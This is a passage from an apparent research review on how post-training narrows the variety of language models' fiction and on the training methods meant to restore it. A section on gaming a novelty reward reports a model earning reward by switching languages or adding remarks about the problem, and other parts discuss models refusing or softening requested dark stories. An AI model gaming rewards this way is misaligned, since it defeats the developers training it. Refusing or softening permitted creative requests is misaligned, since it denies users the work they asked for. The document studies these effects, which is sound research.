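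| Average review length | 109 characters | 457 characters |
| Sentiment, from −1 to 1 | −0.75 to 0.97 | Almost all near 1 |

The chat model's customers were therefore less varied than the base model's, which is an odd result for a process meant to reduce bias.

The reviews come closest to showing softening in this study, because the customers in the chat model's reviews almost never complained. Part of the gap in sentiment probably comes from length. The scoring program, VADER, adds up ratings for individual words and compresses the total to between −1 and 1, so longer texts tend to get more extreme scores. One word rated 3 gives a score of 0.61, and four such words give 0.95. But length can't explain the lack of complaints, since a long negative review would score close to −1. There is also no obvious reason for harmlessness training to remove complaints about a coffee machine, which harm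 nobody. Raters who prefer pleasant text could also have caused the lack of complaints.

In the second experiment, Mohammadi had each model complete the phrase "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. Hopper was a computer scientist who helped develop the programming language COBOL. The chat model's completions fell into four groups, including biographical sketches and lists of interesting facts. The average similarity between completions, based on shared words, was 0.35 for the chat model and 0.16 for the base model. When Mohammadi changed the end of a sentence to "She was not", the chat model soon returned to one of its usual descriptions, much as text-davinci-002 had returned to its attractors.

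Some of the variety in the base model's biographies of Hopper came from errors. One gives her a degree from the "University of New York", while one of the chat model's biographies correctly mentions Vassar College. The chat model also made mistakes, including a wrong birthday. A factual prompt is a poor test of inventiveness because accurate biographies should resemble each other.

In the last experiment, which is closer to fiction, each model wrote 100 continuations of "Steve is the CEO of a startup company", and Mohammadi computed the entropy of the five most likely next tokens at every step. The average was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model. The maximum, if all five tokens were equally likely, would be 2.32. The base model was in effect choosing among roughly 2.8 equally likely tokens, and the chat model among 1.9.

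Together, the experiments show that the chat model's output was narrower, but they can't show that harmlessness training was responsible. Meta's post-training included supervised fine-tuning and a reward that combined a helpfulness model with a safety model. Comparing the base model with the finished assistant measures their combined effect. The chat template may also have narrowed the output in the first experiment, though the other two used plain text.

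Mohammadi concludes that training blocked many continuations that had nothing to do with toxic or biased content. If so, the safety data aren't obviously the cause. A similar loss of variety also happens without safety data, as in Kirk and colleagues' summaries and GX-Chen and colleagues' task of choosing between two numbers, though harmlessness training may still add to the loss.

None of Mohammadi's prompts asked for anything dark, so the study provides no evidence about refusal or softened violence. Li and colleagues found less conflict and surprise after post-training, but slightly more fear and sadness than in the human stories. A general aversion to dark material should have reduced fear and sadness too. But a model could still express these emotions while avoiding descriptions of cruelty, for example by keeping the sadness of a massacre and leaving out the killing.

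### Changing only the safety data

Neither Mohammadi's comparison nor Li and colleagues' changes only the safety data. Comparing two assistants trained with and without harmlessness data, like the pair in *Constitutional AI*, could isolate the effect of that data if both had the same base model, helpfulness data and KL penalty. The helpfulness-only model would get ordinary data instead, so that both had the same amount of training. Every stage of its training, including SFT, would have to exclude safety examples, because a model can learn to refuse by imitating refusals.

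The two assistants would then write stories for several kinds of request.

| Possible effect | Requests | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Stories with cruel or violent themes | Share of requests the model declines |
| Softening | The same themes, with a bleak ending specified | Readers' judgements of whether the story contains the cruelty and the ending requested |
| Narrowing elsewhere | Stories with no dark theme | Variety, originality and quality |

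Researchers would need to measure refusal and softening together. In September 2025, OpenAI changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to "safe completion", which it expected to make answers more helpful near a safety limit. The non-explicit story about the train is an answer of this kind. If models move from refusals to partial help, the number of refusals will fall while the number of softened stories rises. Counting only refusals would then make the problem appear to be going away.

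Refusals can also distort a measure of variety. If eight of twenty answers are the same refusal, 28 of the 190 possible pairs are identical, and the diversity score drops even if the twelve stories are as varied as before. Diversity scores should therefore cover only the stories the model wrote, with refusals reported separately. Readers shouldn't know which model wrote each story, and they should judge stories that people wrote for the same prompts, since human writers may soften a bleak idea too. Each version of the model would need several training runs, because random variation in a single run can determine which answers the model still gives after training.

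Training a third assistant could show whether the problem comes from the goal of harmlessness or from the examples used to teach it. Its harmlessness data would mark well-written dark stories as good answers and requests for real help with violence as ones to refuse. If this assistant wrote the massacre as requested and still refused the dangerous requests, developers could keep the goal and change the data.

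### Intended limits

Developers want some of these effects. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes safeguards that make its models more careful with sexualised roleplay and graphic content when a user is under 18. If a 14-year-old gets a tamer story than an adult would, the training has worked. Similarly, few people would say a model lacks creativity because it refuses to write sexual stories about children.

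A limit on subject matter can also leave plenty of room for invention. Greek tragedians usually kept killings off stage and had a messenger describe them, yet their plays are neither timid nor alike. Mode collapse is a different problem because it reduces the variety of stories on permitted subjects. Content rules can't explain why so many models write about a lighthouse keeper named Elias, since many other characters would be just as harmless. Zhang and colleagues' safety check on Verbalized Sampling suggests that models can give more varied answers without becoming less safe.

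Subject and invention are harder to separate when a model softens a story. The user who asked about the soldier wanted a man who takes part in a massacre and feels nothing. If the model gives him a conscience, the story still includes a massacre but is no longer the one the user had in mind.

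## Training that rewards originality and difference

In 2025 four groups of researchers tried to make models less repetitive by changing what preference training rewards. Three adapted DPO and the fourth adapted reinforcement learning. All four faced the problem that a story can differ from the others because it is original or because it is bad.

### Choosing rare answers among the good ones

In a common form of DPO training, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and developers pair the best answer with the worst. Training then minimises

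$$\ell(y_w, y_l) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept this formula but changed how they chose the pairs. Their method, DivPO, puts every answer whose score is within a threshold of $\rho$ per cent of the top of the range in a good group, and every answer equally close to the bottom in a bad group. It then pairs the rarest answer in the good group, as the preferred answer, with the most common one in the bad group, as the rejected answer.

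Suppose a model has written four stories about a night at a lighthouse, with quality and rarity both scored out of 10.

| Story | Quality | Rarity |
|---|---|---|
| A. A keeper saves the lamp in a storm, well told | 9 | 1 |
| B. The lamp's last night, told through a repairman's invoices | 8 | 7 |
| C. A keeper saves the lamp in a storm, clumsily told | 4 | 2 |
| D. Disconnected sentences about lamps and teeth | 3 | 9 |

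Ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer A to D. The model would learn to write well, but also to write the usual story, because A is both better and more common than D. The scores run from 3 to 9, so with $\rho$ at 30 per cent each group spans 1.8 points. A and B then count as good and C and D as bad, and DivPO trains the model to prefer B to C. With $\rho$ at 10 per cent, each group contains only one story and DivPO picks the same pair as DPO.

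Lanchantin and colleagues measured an answer's rarity in three ways: by how improbable it was under the model, by how uncommon its words were, and by another language model's judgement. They first had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct invent 10,000 people, each with a name, birthplace and job. More than one in ten were called Astrid. Averaged across the three attributes, the number of different values was 24 per cent of the number of valid answers. This fell to 8.5 per cent after DPO and rose to 54 per cent after the best version of DivPO, with almost no change in the reward model's quality score. This was an easy case, however, because the only quality requirement in training was a valid format.

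In the second task, the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30 per cent, DivPO's lists contained 74.6 per cent more unique words than DPO's and scored 6.4 per cent lower for quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", sixteen lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared eleven times. Sixteen lists from the DivPO model contained 58 different words, including "maelstrom" and "ennui", and had the same average quality score.

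The paper's abstract describes the 74.6 per cent as an increase in story diversity, but the figure comes from these word lists. When Lanchantin and colleagues used the lists as seeds for whole stories, the gain was much smaller. Stories from DivPO's lists had 15 per cent more unique words than stories from DPO's lists and 6 per cent more than stories from the original model's, while their quality was 2 per cent below DPO's. The original Llama model wrote all the stories, so this test didn't measure how a model trained with DivPO writes. Unique words are also a weak measure of variety in fiction. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training made Olmo 3's stories more varied in wording but more similar in meaning.

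### Weighting answers by how unusual they are

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, kept all the pairs and changed how much the model learns from each. Their *diversified DPO* (DDPO) multiplies the loss by the deviation $\delta_w$ of the preferred answer, which is its average distance from the other answers to the same prompt:

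$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta_w\,\ell(y_w,y_l)\big]$$

The distance can measure differences in meaning, style or both. For each prompt, the researchers rescaled the deviations so that the smallest was 0 and their sum equalled the number of answers. If we treat the four rarity scores as deviations and rescale them linearly, the weights are 0 for A, 1.6 for B, 0.27 for C and 2.13 for D. The model learns a lot from B's win over C and nothing from A's win over D. D's weight is the largest but has no effect, because D never wins.

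Chung and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on stories from WritingPrompts, using Reddit users' upvotes as the measure of quality. They then collected four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. The best model's stories were nearly as varied as the human ones and scored about as highly as GPT-4o's on a reward model trained on upvotes.

Five members of the research team also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them.

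| Comparison | DDPO preferred | Other model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Best story, against GPT-4o | 68% | 24% |
| More varied set, against GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |
| Best story, against ordinary DPO | 50% | 34% |
| More varied set, against ordinary DPO | 62% | 26% |

The comparison with ordinary DPO is the fairer test of the new objective, because both models learned from the same human stories. Their stories differed by a statistically significant amount in variety but not in quality. However, the judges' agreement about variety was only 0.12, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judges also read summaries of the stories, which could hide bad prose.

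One prompt was a line of dialogue, "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." Three of GPT-4o's four stories were about a new or future king's self-doubt. DDPO's stories included a president who cannot bring himself to take a life, a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage, and a child who discovers while diving that the family hunts marine spirits. The last story is different, but its summary contains no king, so the story may not have followed the prompt.

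### Asking raters what is creative

DivPO and DDPO reward difference from other answers to the same prompt, which isn't the same as originality. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, came closer to rewarding originality by using human ratings of creativity. They collected more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 psychological tests of creativity, such as inventing uses for an object or completing a sentence. At least two people had rated each response. The researchers made 42,058 English training pairs in which the preferred response had the higher rating.

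Their method, CrPO, then weights each pair by four properties of the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CrPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[W\,\ell(y_w,y_l)\big], \qquad W = c_1\,\delta_w + c_2\,N_w + c_3\,S_w + c_4\,Q_w$$

$W$ is the weight of the pair, and the constants $c_1$ to $c_4$ set how much each property counts. Diversity, $\delta_w$, is the same kind of distance that DDPO uses. Novelty, $N_w$, is the absolute difference between how loosely related the words within a response are and how loosely related they usually are in responses to that prompt, so a response with unusually closely related words also counts as novel. Surprise, $S_w$, is higher when another language model assigns the response a lower probability. Quality, $Q_w$, is a reward model's score.

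On held-out tasks, the CrPO models scored higher for novelty, diversity and surprise than GPT-4o and the other existing assistants, with little loss of quality. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers measured these three properties with the formulas they had used in training. But ordinary DPO on the same pairs also did better than the existing assistants, so much of the improvement may have come from asking raters about creativity instead of helpfulness. The extra weights improved the results further. Adding the quality term raised quality but reduced the property each model was meant to improve.

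The results also held up on an outside benchmark, NoveltyBench, where the CrPO models had the highest novelty scores published at the time, although a model trained only to imitate good responses scored higher for quality.

People who judged overall creativity preferred the version with weights for novelty, diversity and surprise to all four baselines, including GPT-4o. The test was small, with four sentence-completion prompts and 320 comparisons across 20 pairs of models, or about 16 per pair. Two equally good models would split 12 to 4 or more unevenly by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

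### Multiplying quality by difference

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Their method, DARLING, uses a classifier trained on human judgements of whether two answers are equivalent. Each answer's reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{DARLING}}(x,y_i) = r(x,y_i) \times \mathrm{Div}(y_i)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\mathrm{Div}$ is the share of the other answers to the prompt that differ from this one. The algorithm makes answers more likely if they score above the average for their prompt, and less likely if they score below it.

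If the classifier treats the two stories about a keeper in a storm as equivalent, A and C each differ from two of the other three stories, while B and D differ from all three.

| Story | Quality | Quality minus average | Quality × difference | Product minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +3 | 6.00 | +1.08 |
| B | 8 | +2 | 8.00 | +3.08 |
| C | 4 | −2 | 2.67 | −2.25 |
| D | 3 | −3 | 3.00 | −1.92 |

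A reward for quality alone favours story A most, and DARLING favours story B most. Both rewards discourage story D, but DARLING discourages story C slightly more than D, even though C is better.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama assistants on 10,000 prompts from real users. They compared DARLING with GRPO, which uses the same kind of reinforcement learning but rewards only quality. The creative writing scores come from EQ-Bench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the writing. The last column shows the number of different answers out of ten on NoveltyBench.

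| Model | Creative writing score | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original assistant | 636 | 5.28 |
| After GRPO | 659 | 2.08 |
| After DARLING | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original assistant | 737 | 2.95 |
| After GRPO | 1261 | 2.31 |
| After DARLING | 1531 | 4.26 |

DARLING mainly kept the smaller model from losing variety, while the larger model became more varied than it had been before this training. GRPO normally rescales the scores for each prompt, which magnifies trivial differences between answers. Li and colleagues removed this step as well as adding the classifier, and the large gain required both changes. The smaller model's count rose only to 3.35 with the classifier alone, and was 2.28 with only the rescaling removed.

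Claude's ratings favoured the smaller DARLING model most on two criteria, "Interesting and Original" and "Avoids Cliche". This is some evidence of originality within single texts, though it comes from one AI judge, not readers.

### Gaming a reward for novelty

Rewarding a model only for difference would favour nonsense. Strings of random letters would score highly because they differ from one another and are harder for a language model to predict than published stories.

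Less obvious tricks appear in real training. Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. On mathematics problems, the model often earned this reward by switching to another language or by adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Its first answers were right 22.5 per cent of the time, compared with 23.4 per cent when the reward was for correctness alone and 26.9 per cent with DARLING. On open-ended prompts, the sequence count did not visibly reduce quality, but the model gave only 3.59 different answers out of ten on average, compared with 5.49 with DARLING.

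Rewarding differences in meaning can also make stories less varied in other ways. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, trained one model to maximise the embedding distance between its stories, a measure of how much they differ in meaning. The distance rose from 0.125 to 0.230, but the stories were less evenly spread between description, action and dialogue than the original assistant's.

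All four methods have some protection against rewarding nonsense. DivPO's threshold keeps story D out of the good group. In DDPO and CrPO, the weights can't turn a losing answer into a winning one, so a strange answer is rewarded only if people preferred it. DARLING multiplies the two scores, so a very poor answer gets little reward for being different, and its classifier doesn't count rewording as a difference.

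These protections depend on the quality judgements. If a reward model overrates an incoherent story, DivPO may choose it precisely because it is rare. DivPO's threshold is also relative to the best answer in the pool, so when all the answers are bad, it still prefers one of them. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos set a fixed minimum in their own method, DivLM:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\mathrm{quality}} & \text{if } R_{\mathrm{quality}} < \tfrac{2}{3} \\ R_{\mathrm{quality}} + R_{\mathrm{diversity}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

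A story gets one third of a point each for following the prompt, being complete and containing no remarks about the task. It must pass at least two of these checks to get any reward for diversity in genre, tone, style and names. A malformed story scores −1. The checks exclude gibberish but don't require good writing.

### Do the gains survive later tests?

In October 2026 Matthews and Hamilton, who had found heavy repetition in more than a million poems, wrote that new post-training techniques for this problem had had "minimal impact". They said this in one sentence of background, without naming DivPO, DDPO or CrPO. They didn't test any such technique, but other researchers' results partly support the claim.

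DivPO has done poorly in two later tests. When Li and colleagues, a team that included three of DivPO's developers, applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, the number of different answers fell from 5.28 to 4.34, though this was still more than the 2.08 after GRPO. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) compared DivPO with their own method, ReDiPO, on three assistants. The table again shows the number of different answers among ten on NoveltyBench.

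| Model | Base model | Original assistant | After DivPO | After ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

Lanchantin and colleagues had trained and tested DivPO on the same narrow tasks, whereas in these tests it was trained on general prompts and then tested on a separate benchmark. Samuel and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that DivPO chooses among answers the assistant already gives, so it can't recover ones that post-training has made very rare. However, they were testing a competitor to their own method and may have tuned it less carefully. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation for the fall that Li and colleagues found, since some of them had developed DivPO.

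ReDiPO uses the base model to supply answers the assistant lacks. The base model and the assistant each write 16 answers to a prompt, and the assistant rewrites the base model's answers in its own style. Filters then remove unsafe answers and any that score more than 15 per cent below the assistant's average. Samuel and colleagues then pair remaining answers with similar quality scores and mark the more unusual one in each pair as preferred.

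If the assistant had written all four lighthouse stories, their average quality would be 6 and the filter would remove everything below 5.1. That would leave A and B, and the method would train the model to prefer B. The two are nearly equal in quality, so the model would learn mostly to prefer the less usual story. When Samuel and colleagues formed pairs at random instead, Olmo 3 gave 5.76 different answers, almost the same as before training, so the gain came from preferring unusual answers and not just from further training.

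DDPO clearly increases variety, but the quality of its output is in doubt. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained Llama 3.1 8B with three methods and had people rate sets of five stories for 30 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. One method was DQO, which also optimises quality and difference in meaning together (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026, *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*).

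| Method | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 |

In an automatic check, only 1.7 per cent of DDPO's stories were complete, compared with 73 per cent of the original assistant's. This seems to contradict the original study, in which judges preferred DDPO's stories to GPT-4o's. The discrepancy may have arisen because those judges read summaries, which can make an unfinished story look coherent. The weights for unusual stories may not have caused the low completion rate. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos gave Llama further pretraining on novels and short stories, without any reward for difference, only 11 per cent of its stories were complete. Training on long human texts may teach a model to start stories that it can't finish in the space available.

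"Minimal impact" is therefore a fair description of DivPO in these tests, but not of DARLING, ReDiPO or DivLM. People rated DivLM's stories well for both quality and variety. DivLM and ReDiPO have so far been tested mainly by their developers, and only on models with up to 9 billion parameters.

The measured variety may also be superficial. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that story openings and emotional patterns still converged under training meant to preserve diversity. It tentatively suggests that the model exploits hidden preferences in the training signal, which training then amplifies. *Narrative Flattening* criticises DivPO and DDPO for relying on words and embedding distances without specifying which features of a story are worth keeping. DivLM specifies four such features, but a model could vary all of them and still end every story with a reconciliation.

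### Helpfulness and safety after training

Developers are unlikely to adopt a training method that makes a model more original if it also stops the model from being a useful or safe assistant. The main experiments in the four 2025 papers measured quality in some form, but none included a standard safety test.

DARLING has the best evidence on helpfulness. On AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, GPT-4o preferred the smaller DARLING model's answers to a reference model's 55 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent before training and 49 per cent for GRPO. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING scored 31 per cent and GRPO 34, a difference within the margin of error. But one of Li and colleagues' examples shows the model disobeying an instruction. A user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter assistant answered "Amazon"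 all four times. The DARLING model named three different shops in four answers, but explained its choice at length every time.

Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that CrPO models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers, even to prompts that didn't ask for them, but gave no figures. Their dataset includes responses to tests of malevolent creativity, in which a harmful idea can earn a high rating, so the data, rather than the goal of originality, may have caused this.

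Samuel and colleagues did measure safety. They trained Qwen3 4B with DDPO and ReDiPO on the same 5,500 prompts from DDPO's original training data.

| Measure | Original assistant | DDPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers out of ten | 2.56 | 6.83 | 5.88 |
| Conversation quality, from 1 to 10 | 7.45 | 5.29 | 7.38 |
| Precise instructions followed (IFEval) | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded (HarmBench) | 4% | 30% | 8% |

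DDPO made the model's answers the most varied of the three, but it also made the model much less obedient and less safe. The training data, rather than the reward for unusual answers, may explain some or all of this decline. DDPO was designed to learn from stories people posted on Reddit, while ReDiPO learns from answers in an assistant's style that have passed a safety filter. Training with ordinary DPO on the same Reddit stories would show how much of the decline came from the data.

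With general training prompts, ReDiPO increased variety in all three assistants without making them less safe. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell slightly in each, from 22.5 to 19.2 per cent for Llama, though the changes were within the margin of error. Llama followed precise instructions less often, 68 per cent of the time instead of 74, while Qwen3 stayed about the same and Olmo 3 improved slightly.

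## Training on human writing and with automatic judges of writing

Human writing can provide a target for how varied a model's stories should be, which a reward for rarity doesn't. A hundred people who answer the same prompt will produce a certain range of answers, and a model can learn to match that range. Other researchers have kept reinforcement learning but used an automatic judge of fiction to set the reward.

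### Matching the spread of human answers

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If answer $a$ has probability $\pi(a)$, this *collision probability* is

$$C(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)^2$$

They divided the model's collision probability by people's to get a ratio, $R$. Suppose people split evenly on a yes-or-no question and a model says yes 90 per cent of the time. Two people agree with probability 0.5 and two of the model's answers agree with probability 0.82, so $R$ is 1.64. The model is too uniform if $R$ is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1. For long texts, which almost never match exactly, they used the average similarity between two answers instead of the collision probability.

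Supervised fine-tuning on human answers should bring $R$ to 1, because its loss is lowest when the model gives each answer the same probability as people do. Skobelev and colleagues proved a limit on the remaining gap:

$$|C_{\mathrm{model}} - C_{\mathrm{people}}| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,\mathrm{people}\,\|\,\mathrm{model}\,]}$$

A model that imitates people closely enough can't be much more or less varied than they are. This limit is useful for short answers but not for stories, because the model's divergence from human writing adds up over a text. An average divergence of only 0.01 per token adds up to 6.5 over a story of 650 tokens. Two collision probabilities (the chance that two samples from the same source match) can never differ by more than 1, so the limit rules nothing out when the total divergence is that large.

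In the experiments, four small assistants from the Gemma and Qwen families answered opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on every survey. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, the median ratios of all four stayed within 10 per cent of 1 on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on only a few answers could make the ratio worse, however. The model that had started closest to 1 rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

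Models can also be too varied. On programming problems, both Gemma models were more uniform than human programmers and both Qwen models were more varied. The median ratios between model and human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models closer to 1, where the variety is equal. Some of Qwen's extra variety may have come from errors, since the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

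The ratio also doesn't show whether a model favours the same answer as people do. If 90 per cent of people say yes and a model says no 90 per cent of the time, $R$ is exactly 1.

A model can learn human variety by imitation only if its examples have that variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports a controlled test of this, which the Olmo 3 comparison lacked. The researchers made training sets of about 200,000 short synthetic stories, with 5, 14 or 48 topics, and fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. The training method and the number of examples stayed the same, so the narrow data must have caused the narrow output.

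Their remedy separates the choice of subject from the writing. If $z$ stands for what an answer is about, an ordinary fine-tuned model learns

$$P^{*}(y \mid x) = \sum_z R^{*}(z \mid x)\; Q^{*}(y \mid x, z)$$

where $R^{*}$ is how often each subject comes up in the fine-tuning data and $Q^{*}$ is how those data treat a given subject. The researchers wanted to keep $Q^{*}$ but replace $R^{*}$ with the much wider range of subjects from pretraining.

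To do this, they had another language model tag every passage of the pretraining text with its topic, location, characters and so on. The new model learned to predict the tags and then the passage. In post-training, each answer also came with tags, but almost none of them counted towards the loss. Post-training therefore taught the model how to write an answer on a given subject, while largely preserving how it chose subjects. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes some tags, such as "LOCATION:Baghdad", and then a story to fit them.

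The table gives the average entropy of eight properties of the resulting stories, including genre, location and the main character's name. The last column is the share of the drop in entropy from ordinary SFT that the tags prevented.

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with tags | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1B | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
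| 2.5B | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Scores on reasoning tests hardly changed, and an AI judge's ratings showed that the outputs were more varied at the same level of quality. But these models are too small to write good fiction by any method. One sample from ordinary SFT introduces a girl named Alice "who had a heart as vast as the ocean". A sample from the model with tags begins with soaring crime and a decline in "the medical field", which is less familiar but makes little sense. Developers also can't add the method to an existing base model, because using tags only in post-training left variety close to the level of ordinary SFT.

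Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, describe a method that starts from an existing base model. They assembled more than 90 tasks that have many acceptable answers, such as one person's survey responses, poems in a given form and draws from a probability distribution. Each training example is a task description followed by several answers in random order, and only the answers count towards the loss. The model usually has only the description to go on when it predicts the first answer, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit. For later answers, it can adjust to the ones it has already seen.

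They tested three model families on 22 tasks with many correct answers that a program can check. Each model answered each task 100 times. The table shows the number of different correct answers, averaged over the families.

| Prompt | Base model | Ordinary assistant | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

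Given only a description, the base models were correct less than 20 per cent of the time. The assistants were correct more than 70 per cent of the time, but the Gemma and Qwen assistants mostly repeated themselves, and only about 5 per cent of their correct answers were different from one another. The choice of data mattered as well as the format. When Sorensen and colleagues trained models on 3,900 sequences from ordinary knowledge and reasoning tasks, the models gave 12.7 different correct answers from a description, compared with 21.8 after the same amount of training on tasks with varied answers.

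The gain came with some loss of obedience, as the tuned models often ignored requirements such as "In five words". Their general abilities were also closer to a base model's than to an assistant's. In a human evaluation of one model, Spectrum Tuning produced more distinct acceptable answers than the base model on one set of open-ended prompts but not on another. Sorensen and colleagues say that giving the single best answer and covering the range of good ones may conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.

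They also found that ordinary assistants are worse than base models at adapting to examples in a prompt. On tasks with free-text answers, such as predicting a person's opinion from their earlier ones, the assistant made worse predictions than the base model in 117 of 144 comparisons and better ones in two. A writer who pastes in several pages and asks for more in the same voice depends on this ability to adapt.

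### Fine-tuning on one author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning as ways to make models imitate an author's style. The researchers paid 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers received the same instructions as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which included 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

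The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into short passages. GPT-4o described the content of each passage, and the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the original text. They left the passages that the human writers had to imitate out of the training data.

The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which correspond to the following shares of choices in favour of the model.

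| Readers | Prompted, style | Prompted, quality | Fine-tuned, style | Fine-tuned, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

Trained writers clearly preferred human work to the prompted models' work. They strongly preferred the fine-tuned models' work to human work for style and slightly preferred it for quality, though the true share of quality judgements in its favour could be anywhere from about 52 to 63 per cent. General readers preferred even the prompted models' work for quality, but they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. A program that detects AI text flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages and 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés explained part of the trained writers' dislike of flagged passages, and this effect disappeared after fine-tuning.

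GPT-4o had been through full post-training before this experiment, so training as an assistant had not destroyed its capacity for literary prose, but prompting did not bring that capacity out. Even when given 20 excerpts and a description of the style, the model kept its usual assistant voice until it was trained further on a few books. The amount of text made little difference, and the median cost per author was $81.

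However, besides removing a habit, fine-tuning taught the model a particular author's prose in far more detail than 20 excerpts could. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the same books to a base model and an assistant and comparing the results. The prompted and fine-tuned conditions also differed because only GPT-4o was fine-tuned, and only on 30 of the 50 authors.

The experiment tested only one part of writing. The instructions supplied the events, so neither the people nor the models had to invent a plot, and a 450-word passage doesn't need an ending. Imitating Han Kang well is also nearly the opposite of writing in an original style. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, so the results can't show whether a model's passages would resemble one another.

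*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes a similar experiment and follow-up interviews with the writers who took part. Some were unsettled to learn that they had preferred a model's text, and many argued that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it, not in the result.

### Rewarding stories that a judge likes

Imitation has worked badly for whole stories, at least in smaller models. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 1,388 published short stories. Its score for story quality fell from 18.5 to −60.6 on a scale with a maximum of 108, and its stories were far longer than requested. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 25,000 popular stories from Reddit, and the model's stories became incoherent and repetitive. They attribute this to a known weakness of supervised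 fine-tuning. The model practises continuing human text, so it never learns to recover from its own small mistakes, which accumulate as a story goes on. Imitation may have succeeded with GPT-4o because it wrote short passages from a detailed plan.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model learns from stories it has written. In POLARIS, the reward comes from a large general model, Gemini 3 Flash, which scores each story against a rubric. It awards up to 100 points for six strengths, such as character depth and a distinctive voice, and deducts up to 151 for ten faults, including predictability, generic language and excessive explanation. It can add or subtract another 8 points for anything the rubric misses, and a formula lowers the reward for repetition and the wrong length.

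The method also makes use of human stories. For each prompt, the model writes five stories, and Rajendhran and colleagues add the published story from which they derived the prompt. The model's own stories become more or less likely according to how far they score above or below their average. The human story gets a similar weight,

$$A^{*} = \alpha\,\frac{r^{*} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

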